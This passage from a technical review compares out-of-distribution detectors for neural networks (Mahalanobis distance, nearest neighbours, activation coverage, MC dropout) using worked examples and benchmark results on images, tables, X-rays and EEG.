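| Plus last two convolutional layers | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| Plus last four convolutional layers | 95.5 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 76.2 |

Monitoring earlier layers as well improved detection of digits, textures and scenery, but worsened it when a network trained on CIFAR-100 was shown similar photographs of new objects. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that earlier layers respond to colours, edges and small textures, which these photographs share with the training images. The best layers to monitor therefore depend on the kind of unfamiliar input, which a designer may not know in advance.

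## Monitors that measure distance or density of activations

An on/off pattern keeps one bit per unit, and a box keeps only the two ends of each unit's range. Suppose a unit had activations between 2 and 4 on nearly all training images of a class, but 0.1 on one of them. If an unfamiliar image produces an activation of 0.2, the unit is on, which matches the recorded bit, and the value is inside the box, which runs from 0.1 to 4. Only a record of how often each value occurred would show that 0.2 is unusual. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) criticises on/off monitors for discarding this detail.

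Checking each unit separately also ignores how units vary together. This is true of box monitors and of monitors that use the z-score. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe the z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between an activation and its training average. If a unit's activations follow a bell curve, about 99.7% of them have a z-score between −3 and 3, so a monitor could flag anything outside that range.

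### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance extends the z-score to many units at once by taking into account which units rise and fall together. The monitor usually reads the last hidden layer. Write φ(x) for the list of that layer's activations on input x, N for the number of training images and N꜀ for the number in class c. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set out the calculation as follows:

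μ꜀ = (1/N꜀) Σ φ(xᵢ), summed over the training images of class c

S = (1/N) Σ꜀ Σᵢ (φ(xᵢ) − μ꜀)(φ(xᵢ) − μ꜀)ᵀ, with the inner sum over the images of class c

d꜀(x) = (φ(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ꜀)

Here μ꜀ is the average activation list of class c. S is the covariance matrix, with each unit's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of units elsewhere. The score of a new input x is the smallest d꜀(x) over all classes, so the monitor doesn't need the network's predicted class.

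Suppose the layer has two units, each with a variance of 1, and a covariance of 0.8 between them, so that they usually rise and fall together. One input lies at (+1, +1) from the class average and another at (+1, −1). Both are at a Euclidean distance of √2, about 1.41, and both have z-scores of only 1 or −1. With these numbers, the formula becomes

d = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36

where a and b are the two deviations. The first input scores 0.4/0.36, or about 1.1, and the second scores 3.6/0.36 = 10. The second input gets a score nine times as high because one unit rose while the other fell, which rarely happened in training.

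All classes share one matrix S, since a single class often has too few images to estimate its own. With 1,024 units, S has 524,800 distinct entries, but ImageNet has only about 1,200 training images per class. The method therefore assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape.

A distance monitor that uses one shared covariance for all classes detects unfamiliar inputs less well when the classes' activations differ in shape. For example, suppose the monitor reads one unit, and two equally large classes lie far apart with variances of 1 and 9. The shared variance is 5, and an image's score is its squared distance from the nearest class centre divided by 5. A familiar image two standard deviations from the centre of the wide class is 6 away and scores 36/5 = 7.2. An unfamiliar image four standard deviations from the centre of the narrow class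 is 4 away and scores only 16/5 = 3.2, so it wrongly appears more familiar than the first image.

The original 2018 design altered each input slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, measured the distance at every layer, and combined these distances using weights fitted on known out-of-distribution examples (Sjögren and Trygg, 2021, *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*). Most later work uses the last hidden layer alone.

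### Activation lists of different lengths

The Mahalanobis monitor works much better on some networks than on others. Müller and Hein illustrate this with two ImageNet transformers and NINCO, a set of photographs of new classes from which its makers had removed those containing familiar objects. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the monitor accepted 58.2% of the unfamiliar ones on SwinV2-B and 31.3% on ViT-B16-augreg, although SwinV2-B is the more accurate classifier.

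Müller and Hein trace the difference to the norm of the activation list, ‖φ(x)‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. If the bell-curve assumption held, images of the same class would have nearly equal norms. In SwinV2-B, the norms varied much more than that, both within and between classes. Images with large norms got high scores and images with small norms got low ones, whether or not they were familiar, so unfamiliar images with small norms were classified as familiar.

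Black or single-colour images are an extreme case because they contain little for the network to respond to. Their activations are often weak, so the activation vector has a small norm. Dropout placed just before the output could miss these images for the same reason.

Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every list by its length before calculating anything:

φ̂(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

Scaling each list of activations to length 1 keeps only the proportions between units. For example, (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8). The program then estimates the class averages and the shared covariance from the rescaled lists. The rescaling requires no retraining and adds no setting to tune.

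Rescaling brought SwinV2-B's activations closer to the method's assumption that all classes share the same variance. A measure of the mismatch, where 0 is a perfect match, fell from 0.26 to 0.12 on that model but stayed at 0.05 on ViT-B16-augreg. Rescaling improved detection in 41 of 44 ImageNet models. Two of the three exceptions belong to the augreg family, whose activation lengths needed little correction. In 17 tests with artificial images (noise and plain pictures), the monitor without rescaling accepted at least 10% of the images in ten tests on SwinV2 and fourteen on a CLIP transformer. With rescaling, it did so in none.

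Sjögren and Trygg also saw class-based Mahalanobis monitors fail on noise images, in networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR. Their monitor, DIME, fits a flat surface to the training activations and measures how far a new input's activations lie from it. If two units always had equal activations in training, the surface is the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1). The activations (3, 1) lie √2 away from this line, while (10, 10) lies on it and scores 0, however far it is from the training activations. DIME doesn't need class labels, so it also works for networks that predict numbers. It had no surprising failures on Fashion-MNIST, but over all the experiments its advantage over a Mahalanobis monitor that uses one average for all the training activations was not statistically significant.

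### Distance to the k-th nearest training example

A nearest-neighbour monitor makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It stores the activations of the training images and measures how close a new input comes to them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes the following procedure:

1. Run the training images through the network, record the activations of the last hidden layer, and divide each list by its length.
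2. Do the same for the new input.
3. Calculate the Euclidean distance from the new input to every stored list and sort the distances.
4. Take the k-th smallest distance as the score, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

After rescaling, the distance depends only on the angle between two lists. If the cosine of that angle is c, the distance is √(2 − 2c), which is 0 for lists that point in the same direction and √2 for lists at right angles.

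Suppose a layer has two units and the record holds four rescaled lists, (0.28, 0.96), (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.96, 0.28). A new input with activations (5, 5) becomes (0.71, 0.71), and its two nearest neighbours are both 0.14 away. An input with activations (10, 0) becomes (1, 0), and its two nearest neighbours are 0.28 and 0.63 away. With k = 2, the score is the distance to the second-nearest neighbour, which is 0.14 for the first input and 0.63 for the second.

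A larger k protects against stray training images. If (0.96, 0.28) came from a mislabelled or damaged photograph, that image alone would make (10, 0) look fairly familiar with k = 1. With k = 2, a second training image has to lie nearby too. But if k is too large, images in a small, unusual group of training images look unfamiliar because the group doesn't contain enough neighbours.

The distance to the k-th nearest training example roughly measures density, since it is shorter where training examples are more crowded. It can account for classes whose activations form curved or separate clusters, which a single Gaussian distribution would describe badly. The disadvantage is that it requires more storage. Storing 1,024 activations for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes about 4.9 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, while the class averages and covariance matrix of a Mahalanobis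 monitor take about 8 megabytes.

### Neuron activation coverage

Neuron activation coverage measures density one unit at a time. The idea comes from software testing, where code that the tests rarely run is more likely to contain undetected bugs. Liu and colleagues apply this idea to the values a unit can take, and treat those that were rare in training as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

They don't use the activation alone. They also take into account how strongly the unit affects the network's decision, which they measure by how far the output is from uniform. With C classes and output probabilities pᵢ, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution u to the output is

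D = −(1/C) Σᵢ log pᵢ − log C

This is 0 when all classes are equally probable and grows as the network becomes more confident. For a unit with activation zⱼ, the gradient ∂D/∂zⱼ measures how fast D changes with that activation. The unit's state is

sⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · zⱼ · ∂D/∂zⱼ))

This is a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α controls its steepness. A unit that hardly affects the output has a state near 0.5.

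In preparation, the program divides the range of states into bins and counts the training images that fall into each bin for each unit. The coverage of a state is

coverage = min(O / O*, 1)

where O is the number of training images in the state's bin and O* is the number needed for full coverage. The monitor averages the coverage over all units in a layer and adds up the layers. A low total indicates an unfamiliar input.

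For example, suppose a network with two classes outputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient of D with respect to each logit is that class's probability minus 1/C, so the gradients are 0.4 and −0.4. If a unit in the last hidden layer has an activation of 0.5 and weights of 0.06 to the first logit and −0.04 to the second, the gradient of D with respect to that activation is 0.06 × 0.4 + (−0.04) × (−0.4) = 0.04. Multiplying by the activation gives 0.02. With α = 100, the unit's state is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

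Suppose the record comes from 1,000 training images, the range has 50 equal bins and O* is 50. If 30 training images fell into the bin that contains 0.88, the coverage is 30/50 = 0.6. For another input, the unit has the same activation, but the output probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The gradient is 0.01, the product is 0.005 and the state is about 0.62. If only four training images fell into the bin that contains 0.62, the coverage is 4/50 = 0.08. An on/off monitor would treat the unit identically in both cases. Coverage is capped at 1, so a bin with 200 training images gets the same coverage as a bin with 50. The cap stops large groups of similar training images from dominating the average.

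The two outputs in this example differ in confidence, so coverage partly reuses the information in softmax confidence. Liu and colleagues tested the components separately in the last block of an ImageNet network. Activations alone gave an AUROC of 89.42 out of 100, and the deviation of the output from uniform gave 80.96. Combining both with the gradient of the logits gave 94.57.

The method needs a backward pass to compute the gradient as well as the forward pass. For a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, 1,000 training images were enough to prepare it, and processing them took less than 8 seconds. ViM, a competing detector that combines activations with logits, took about 18 minutes to prepare.

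### The three monitors on image classifiers

Liu and colleagues compared coverage with 21 other detectors under the OpenOOD rules. The table gives averages for ResNet-18 networks over four OOD datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures, and scenery (Places365). Both measures are in percent.

| Monitor | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
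|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron activation coverage | 94.60 | 18.31 | 86.98 | 40.14 |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.96 | 24.27 | 82.40 | 53.65 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.72 | 32.22 | 69.39 | 72.26 |

Coverage had the best average of all the detectors when Liu and colleagues published these results. For CIFAR-100, it scored 93.15 on digits and 92.40 on house numbers, about 11 and 8 points ahead of nearest neighbours, but only 73.05 on Places365, where nearest neighbours scored 79.43. A user who expects unfamiliar scenery would therefore do better with nearest neighbours on this network.

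Coverage's lead over nearest neighbours also nearly disappears for near-OOD images. When the training data was CIFAR-10 and the OOD data was photographs of other objects, coverage averaged 90.88 and nearest neighbours averaged 90.64.

On ImageNet, the ranking of the methods depends on the network. On ResNet-50, the AUROC averaged over three out-of-distribution datasets was 95.3 for coverage, 90.2 for nearest neighbours and 74.2 for Mahalanobis distance. On a vision transformer, it was 93.2 for coverage, 90.8 for nearest neighbours and 92.6 for Mahalanobis distance, which beat coverage on two of the three datasets.

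Coverage also has more settings to tune. Each monitored layer needs its own steepness (α), number of bins and value of O*, which Liu and colleagues chose using OOD validation images. The steepness matters most. In the last block of the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC was 93.21 with α = 100 but 54.69, close to chance, with α = 1,000. The OOD validation images for ImageNet came from OpenImage-O, which also supplied one of the three test sets, although no image was in both.

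### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent comparison is Müller and Hein's 2025 test of 44 ImageNet models. Averaged over all the models and five OOD datasets, the share of unfamiliar images accepted was 34.9% for Mahalanobis with rescaled activations, 41.9% for ViM, 42.5% for ordinary Mahalanobis, 48.9% for nearest neighbours and 52.7% for softmax confidence. The test didn't include coverage, so it doesn't show whether coverage would still lead.

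Ordinary Mahalanobis beat nearest neighbours in this comparison, but Liu and colleagues found the opposite on both CIFAR datasets and on ResNet-50. Differences in training may explain much of this disagreement. Müller and Hein tested two ResNet-50 networks. With one, Mahalanobis accepted 49.5% of unfamiliar images and nearest neighbours accepted 67.8%. With the other, trained by a contrastive method that pulls images of the same class together, Mahalanobis accepted 95.5% and nearest neighbours 47.0%. Rescaling the second network's activations reduced the Mahalanobis figure to 44.5%.

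The choice of network can matter more than the choice of monitor. With CIFAR-100 as training data, rescaled Mahalanobis accepted 72.9% of unfamiliar images on ResNet-18 but 18.6% on a small vision transformer. The transformer had the advantage of pretraining on a much larger image collection, which may have contained objects similar to those in the unfamiliar images.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on out-of-distribution data consisting of house numbers, 50 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes and random noise. The average AUROC was 0.8967 for nearest neighbours and 0.6790 for ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The test is small, but it confirms that Mahalanobis distance without rescaling can do badly on a standard network.

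### Feature collapse

All three monitors depend on the network giving unfamiliar inputs different activations from familiar ones. Training doesn't ensure this, because a classifier only has to separate its known classes and can ignore anything in the input that doesn't help it do so. It may therefore give an unfamiliar input the same activations as a familiar one, which is called feature collapse.

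Suppose each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The classes differ only in x₁, and x₂ is always 0 in the training data. The network may learn a unit that computes max(0, x₁) and ignores x₂. The familiar input (1, 0) and the unfamiliar input (1, 100) then both give an activation of 1. The network classifies its training data perfectly without x₂, and the training objective doesn't reward keeping it.

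Every monitor on this layer gives the two inputs the same score because their activations are identical. Monitors on later layers do too, since those layers receive only this layer's output. MC dropout also fails to distinguish the inputs if it switches off units only after the collapse, because each mask then has the same effect on both. Better formulas, more training images or more passes cannot recover the difference.

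Partial collapse can also make an unfamiliar input undetectable. If the unit computes max(0, x₁ + 0.001x₂), the unfamiliar input gives 1.1 instead of 1. If familiar inputs give activations from 0.5 to 2, no monitor of this unit alone can distinguish 1.1 from an ordinary value.

An earlier layer may still contain the missing information. In the example, a monitor on the input itself would detect the 100. But early layers also respond to differences that don't matter, such as a new background colour, so monitoring them can cause false alarms.

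### Which layers to monitor

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of adding earlier layers to the coverage monitor. Their ResNets have four successive blocks, and the table gives the average AUROC in percent.

| Blocks monitored | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth only | 93.21 | 58.37 | 94.57 |
| Third and fourth | 94.35 | 85.25 | 95.05 |
| Second to fourth | 94.46 | 86.94 | 95.23 |
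| All four | 94.60 | 86.98 | 95.29 |

On CIFAR-100, coverage of the fourth block alone was only slightly better than chance, and adding the third block raised the AUROC by 27 points. Feature collapse in the fourth block could explain only part of this pattern, because the nearest-neighbour monitor uses that block's output and reached an AUROC of 82.40 on the same benchmark. The activations there therefore did differ between familiar and unfamiliar images. Coverage failed to detect much of that difference, perhaps because it checks each unit separately or because its settings were poorly suited to that block.

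Adding layers doesn't help every monitor. Liu and colleagues also tested a version of the Mahalanobis monitor that combines several layers. With CIFAR-10 as training data, combining layers raised the AUROC on digits from 90.10 to 99.17 but lowered it on house numbers from 91.18 to 66.56, on scenery from 84.90 to 52.47, and on near-OOD photographs from 84.20 to 60.43. Yahiaoui and colleagues' explanation for a similar trade-off in their box monitor may also apply here, since new scenes share colours and edges with the training photographs, unlike white digits on black.

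The layer just before the last may be the most useful single layer to monitor. Sjögren and Trygg tried several distance monitors on each block of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For every monitor, the second-to-last block gave the best median result. Early blocks were generally worst, but the first block was best at detecting badly cropped images with black borders. When Liu and colleagues searched for the best weighting of the four blocks on CIFAR-10, the third block also received the largest weight, twice that of the fourth. The weighted version raised the AUROC from 94.60 to 95.80.

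### Tighter class clusters

Monitors might work better when each class forms a compact cluster, because more of the space between classes is then empty. CenterLoss, a training penalty, produces such clusters by pulling each training image's activations towards the average for its class. Ray tested how this penalty affects detection.

The detector combines activations from the second and fourth blocks of a ResNet-18, rescales them and calculates the Mahalanobis distance. A small extra network then merges this distance with the similarity to the nearest class average and the entropy of the output. Ray trained the extra network on CIFAR-10 images, house numbers and noise, so the CIFAR-100 classes were the only completely new kind of input in the test.

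| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 classes | AUROC, noise | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without CenterLoss | 0.9311 | 0.9372 | 0.9079 | 1.0000 | 0.9483 |
| With CenterLoss | 0.9340 | 0.9163 | 0.8955 | 0.9980 | 0.9366 |

CenterLoss made the clusters about three times as compact by Ray's measure and slightly improved accuracy, but it lowered the average AUROC from 0.9483 to 0.9366. Shrinking the familiar clusters alone should have made detection easier. The penalty may also have drawn unfamiliar images towards the clusters, which would be a form of feature collapse. Ray suggests that the penalty compressed the space between classes and made the covariance matrix less reliable, but didn't test either explanation. Ray uses "feature collapse" differently, for activations that vary mostly along a single direction.

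The comparison uses one training run of each version. Ray repeated the version with CenterLoss from five random seeds, and its average AUROC ranged from 0.9209 to 0.9448, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. The difference of 0.0117 between the two versions is not much larger than that standard deviation. The single run without CenterLoss had a higher average AUROC than all five runs with it, which makes an effect plausible, but Ray did not repeat that version. Ray's test of layer choice, in which removing the second block lowered the average AUROC from 0.9366 to 0.9270, calls for the same caution because it also relied on a single run.

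## Direct comparisons on unfamiliar inputs

Both studies by Olber and colleagues found that methods based on recorded activation patterns detected unfamiliar images and objects better than MC dropout did. Other experiments that tested both kinds of detector on the same task had mixed results. Activation monitors did better on several tabular datasets and some images of pure noise, dropout did better on brain signals, and the two often performed similarly on ordinary photographs.

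### Regression on tables of numbers

In *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026) compared MC dropout, a deep ensemble and activation coverage on ten public regression datasets covering subjects such as wine, concrete and bike sharing. For each dataset, they trained a three-layer network with 128 units per hidden layer. The units used SELU, a function that grows with positive sums and levels off for negative ones.

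The MC dropout network had a dropout layer after each linear layer, and its uncertainty was the standard deviation of the predictions from ten passes. The paper doesn't state the dropout rate. The ensemble had ten networks, each trained on a different random resample of the data, and its uncertainty was the standard deviation of their ten predictions.

Coverage measures how common each unit's state was in training. The original version works only for classifiers, because the state depends on how far the class probabilities are from uniform. Franke and colleagues replace that quantity with the Mahalanobis distance between the network's prediction and its average prediction on familiar data. For a network with one output, the distance is the number of standard deviations between the prediction and the average. If predictions average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, a prediction of 65 has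 a distance of 1.5. The uncertainty is the inverse of the total coverage, so an input with half the coverage gets twice the uncertainty.

To make unfamiliar inputs, they added noise to every feature of each data point. The noise averaged four standard deviations of the feature, so a feature with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10 moved to around 80. They calculated the correlation between each method's uncertainty and a label of 0 for familiar inputs or 1 for shifted ones. Coverage had the highest correlation on six of the ten datasets and was mostly comparable to the other methods on the remaining four.

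Six wins out of ten are modest evidence, because if the three methods were equally good, a given one would still come first on six or more datasets about 8% of the time. The shift is also very large, so the test gives little information about inputs closer to the training data. If a feature follows a bell curve, that feature alone, without any network, would separate shifted inputs from familiar ones with an AUROC of about 0.99.

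Coverage also had an advantage in tuning. Franke and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data, generated an equal amount of shifted data, and used both to choose coverage's settings, so the settings were well matched to the kind of shift in the test. This may matter a good deal, since Liu and colleagues found that a poor choice of one setting could reduce coverage's performance almost to chance.

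The choice of metric adds another uncertainty, because correlation depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 3. If three unfamiliar ones score 4, 5 and 6, the correlation between the scores and the labels is 0.88. If they score 4, 5 and 100, it falls to 0.47, but the AUROC is 1 in both cases because every unfamiliar input scores higher than every familiar one. Without AUROCs, it isn't clear whether coverage ranked the inputs better or only produced more even scores.

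A second test used only familiar data and measured the correlation between each method's uncertainty and the squared prediction error. Coverage had the lowest correlation of the three methods on seven of the ten datasets. Franke and colleagues conclude that coverage responds mainly to OOD inputs and not to ordinary errors. This conclusion also depends on the first test, because random scores would have a low correlation with the error too. The low correlation is a weakness for a user who wants a single alarm for both unfamiliar inputs and large errors.

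### Photographs

Ray's CIFAR-10 tests of the CenterLoss penalty also included MC dropout and a deep ensemble. The dropout network was a ResNet-18 with one dropout layer (rate 0.5) just before the output. Ray ran 20 passes per image and used mutual information as the score. The ensemble had five networks, and its score was the variance of each class probability, summed over the classes. The table lists each detector's AUROCs and the accuracy of the network behind it.

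| Detector | Network accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 classes | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 87.1% | 0.8593 | 0.8266 | 0.9135 | 0.8665 |
| MC dropout | 93.0% | 0.8754 | 0.8387 | 0.9053 | 0.8731 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.3% | 0.8769 | 0.8779 | 0.8934 | 0.8827 |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.1% | 0.8503 | 0.8487 | 0.9911 | 0.8967 |
| Mahalanobis | 87.1% | 0.6066 | 0.5746 | 0.8558 | 0.6790 |
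| Ray's method | 93.1% | 0.9372 | 0.9079 | 1.0000 | 0.9483 |

Nearest neighbours had a higher average than MC dropout only because of the noise images. Without those images, the averages over the house numbers and the CIFAR-100 classes were 0.877 for the ensemble, 0.857 for MC dropout and 0.850 for nearest neighbours. A user who doesn't expect pure noise would have no reason to prefer nearest neighbours on these figures.

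The detectors also ran on different networks. Nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis used the standard network, which was about six percentage points less accurate than the dropout network. A single dropout layer before the output is unlikely to explain such a gap. Ray ended each training run once the loss on validation images had not improved for ten rounds, so the standard network may have stopped training too early. Nearest neighbours might do better with the dropout network's activations, but Ray did not try this.

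Ray's method is not directly comparable with the others, because its final stage trained on noise and on house numbers, though not the ones in the test. On the CIFAR-100 classes, it still had the highest AUROC, 0.9079 compared with 0.8779 for the ensemble.

The house numbers may have helped less than Ray believes. In a version with CenterLoss, leaving them out of the final stage raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.9163 to 0.9222 and the average from 0.9366 to 0.9377. Ray says the AUROC on house numbers fell to 0.8914, but in the results table that figure is for the CIFAR-100 classes.

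An older comparison on the same pair of datasets had very different results. Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a WideResNet, a residual network with more channels per layer, on CIFAR-10 with a dropout rate of 0.3. On house numbers, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.984, the ensemble 0.960 and softmax confidence 0.939. MC dropout was slightly better than softmax confidence.

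Mahalanobis distance scored 0.984 in one study and 0.607 in the other, with the same familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The studies used different networks and monitored different layers. This changed the score far more than switching from dropout to a monitor did within most of the experiments, so a ranking from a single network isn't enough to show which method is better.

Sjögren and Trygg found that MC dropout and their own method, DIME, detected unfamiliar inputs about equally well. They scored MC dropout by entropy over 30 passes, while DIME measures an input's distance from a flat surface fitted to the training activations. Their experiments covered Fashion-MNIST with all shoes left out of training, both CIFAR datasets, and the task of labeling each word of a text with its part of speech. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are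 correct against the share of unfamiliar inputs caught. DIME's average lead over MC dropout was 0.002 and not statistically significant. Softmax confidence was 0.060 behind DIME, and Mahalanobis distance to the class averages was 0.191 behind.

The two methods tie on average but fail on different inputs. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, MC dropout failed to detect noise in which each pixel took one of two extreme values, while DIME had no such failure. With CIFAR-100 as training data, DIME was weaker on blurred and badly cropped images, which MC dropout handled more consistently.

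### Chest X-rays

Berger and colleagues then moved from photographs to CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. In the first task, the network learned to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, and the unfamiliar images showed fractures. In the second, it learned to distinguish lung opacity from fluid around the lungs, and the unfamiliar images showed fractures or pneumonia. They used a deeper and narrower WideResNet, again with a dropout rate of 0.3. The dropout score was the top class probability, averaged over the passes. The AUROCs are averages over three training runs.

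| Detector | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.678 | 0.458 |
| MC dropout | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.704 | 0.445 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| ODIN | 0.841 | 0.862 |

MC dropout improved on softmax confidence in both tasks and clearly outperformed Mahalanobis distance in the first. In the second task, MC dropout and Mahalanobis distance were both close to chance, with Mahalanobis distance slightly ahead. Pneumonia often appears on an X-ray as an opacity, so some of the unfamiliar images in the second task probably looked much like one of the familiar classes.

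To find out why Mahalanobis distance did much worse here than on photographs, Berger and colleagues first looked at the size of the monitored layer, which had 401,408 activations, about ten times as many as in the CIFAR-10 network. Shrinking the layer lowered the AUROC from 0.602 to 0.563 or less. They then plotted the activations and saw that the fracture images overlapped substantially with the two familiar classes, whereas the house numbers had formed a separate group.

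ODIN worked well in both tasks, so detection was possible despite the overlap. It slightly alters each image in the direction that raises the network's confidence, then uses the softmax confidence of the altered image. This works if the change raises confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. The network's response to small changes in an X-ray therefore contained information that neither the distance monitor nor the dropout passes captured. The first task is only limited evidence for MC dropout, which beat Mahalanobis distance by 0.116 but trailed ODIN by 0.145.

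### Brain signals

MC dropout had its clearest success with brain-computer interfaces. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, to recognise which movement a person is making or imagining. Such a classifier can control a device, which should do nothing if the person does something else.

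They trained a separate network for each person on three of four classes, such as left hand, right hand and feet, and tested whether a detector would flag the fourth, such as the tongue. Each class was left out in turn. The network was EEGNeX, a compact convolutional design with eight blocks. MC dropout used 50 passes and predictive entropy, and the ensemble had five networks. The activation monitors included nearest neighbours and DDU, which fits a separate bell-shaped distribution to the activations of each class. The table gives the median AUROC for each dataset.

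| Dataset | People | Recordings per class | Softmax confidence | MC dropout | Deep ensemble | Nearest neighbours | DDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNCI2014 | 9 | 144 | 0.547 | 0.597 | 0.542 | 0.538 | 0.519 |
| Schirrmeister2017 | 12 | 120 | 0.545 | 0.737 | 0.580 | 0.499 | 0.504 |
| Stieger2021 | 62 | 450 | 0.665 | 0.679 | 0.686 | 0.632 | 0.489 |

Across the three datasets combined, MC dropout outperformed every other method by a statistically significant margin, although the ensemble had a slightly higher median on Stieger2021. Mulder and colleagues chose the number of neighbours by testing on the first person in each dataset, including that person's unfamiliar class, and then left that person out of the results. The nearest-neighbour method therefore had the same kind of advantage that coverage had in the regression tests, but it still did worse than MC dropout, so tuning doesn't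 explain the result.

A lack of data may have hurt the monitors. With 144 recordings per class and a quarter set aside for validation and testing, a network trained on three classes had only about 324 training recordings. A record of so few activation lists leaves large gaps between familiar examples. Nearest neighbours did best on Stieger2021, which had the most recordings, but softmax confidence and the ensemble also improved there.

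All the methods did much worse than they usually do on photographs, and for some people they gave familiar movements higher scores than unfamiliar ones. Mulder and colleagues attribute this to the noise in EEG signals, which makes a network uncertain even about movements it was trained on. Predictive entropy includes that aleatoric uncertainty, so it cannot fully separate a badly recorded familiar movement from an unfamiliar one.

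Predictive entropy may nevertheless have been a good choice of dropout score. Mulder and colleagues noticed that familiar recordings often produced higher activations than unfamiliar ones. Weak activations can raise entropy but lower mutual information, so MC dropout might have done worse with mutual information as its score.

The size of dropout's lead on Schirrmeister2017 remains unexplained. Running the network with dropout raised the median AUROC from 0.545 to 0.737, while averaging five separately trained networks raised it only to 0.580. If dropout's gain came simply from comparing several models, the ensemble should have improved more. On the same dataset, MC dropout was better at flagging hand movements than the other classes, while the reverse was true of DDU.

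Detection was better where the network performed better at its main task. On Stieger2021, the rank correlation between classification performance and detection AUROC was 0.83 for MC dropout and 0.62 for nearest neighbours. If the same pattern holds for photographs, the more accurate network in Ray's experiment favoured MC dropout over nearest neighbours.

### Small training sets

Raina and Schmah's study of small training sets tested a Bayesian method other than dropout. They trained variational networks, which learn an average and a spread for each weight, and then sampled 500 networks from these distributions. They compared scores from the sampled networks with scores from an ordinary network, including an input's distance to the nearest training examples.

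The digit classifier was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. The CIFAR-10 classifier started as a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet. For each classifier, the table gives the AUROC averaged over four unfamiliar datasets. The digit classifier was tested on clothing, Japanese characters, printed letters and handwritten characters from many alphabets. The CIFAR-10 classifier was tested on house numbers, CIFAR-100, scenery and textures.

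| Training data | Ordinary network, softmax entropy | Ordinary network, nearest neighbours | Bayesian, predictive entropy | Bayesian, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 digits | 0.468 | 0.860 | 0.858 | 0.867 |
| 1,000 digits | 0.733 | 0.854 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| 5,000 digits | 0.794 | 0.922 | 0.956 | 0.953 |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 0.905 | 0.818 | 0.912 | 0.687 |

The Bayesian scores had their largest advantage over softmax entropy with the fewest digits, but they were about equal to nearest neighbours with 500 digits. Predictive entropy was ahead of nearest neighbours by 0.064 with 1,000 digits and by 0.034 with 5,000.

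With 500 digits, the ordinary network's predictions were more confident for handwritten characters from other alphabets than for real digits, so softmax entropy had an AUROC of 0.145. Nearest neighbours reached 0.991 with the same network and characters. The logits therefore contained the information needed to detect the characters, but softmax entropy discarded it.

On CIFAR-10, the result depends on the Bayesian score used. Predictive entropy did much better than nearest neighbours and mutual information did much worse, although both scores used the same 500 sampled networks. Raina and Schmah attribute mutual information's poor result to the simple prior in this experiment, since it did well on digits with a more flexible prior. Their data therefore don't support a general preference for scores that, like mutual information, measure only disagreement between networks.

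Two aspects of the design favoured the Bayesian side. With 1,000 digits, the Bayesian network classified 95.2% of test images correctly and the ordinary one 88.3%. The nearest-neighbour monitor measured distances between logits, which are ten numbers per image, and did not rescale them. The usual version uses the last hidden layer, which has 512 activations in a ResNet-18.

Raina and Schmah's best score on 1,000 digits combined both ideas. They averaged the logits over the sampled networks, measured distances to neighbours, and compared the closest class with the others. The AUROC was 0.938, up from 0.870 for the same score on the ordinary network. But averaging did not improve plain nearest-neighbour distance on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC was 0.813 for the Bayesian version and 0.818 for the ordinary one.

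### Separating the mechanism from the set-up

A network with one output and dropout just before it lets us compare the two mechanisms with everything else equal. If cⱼ is the contribution of unit j to the prediction (its activation times its weight), the dropout variance is proportional to Σⱼ cⱼ².

The regression version of coverage multiplies each activation by a gradient to get the unit's state. For the last hidden layer, this product comes out at

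± cⱼ / s

where s is the standard deviation of the network's predictions on familiar data, and the sign is plus if the current prediction is above average and minus if it is below. So both methods use the same numbers for this layer. Dropout measures how large the contributions are, while coverage checks how common each one was in training.

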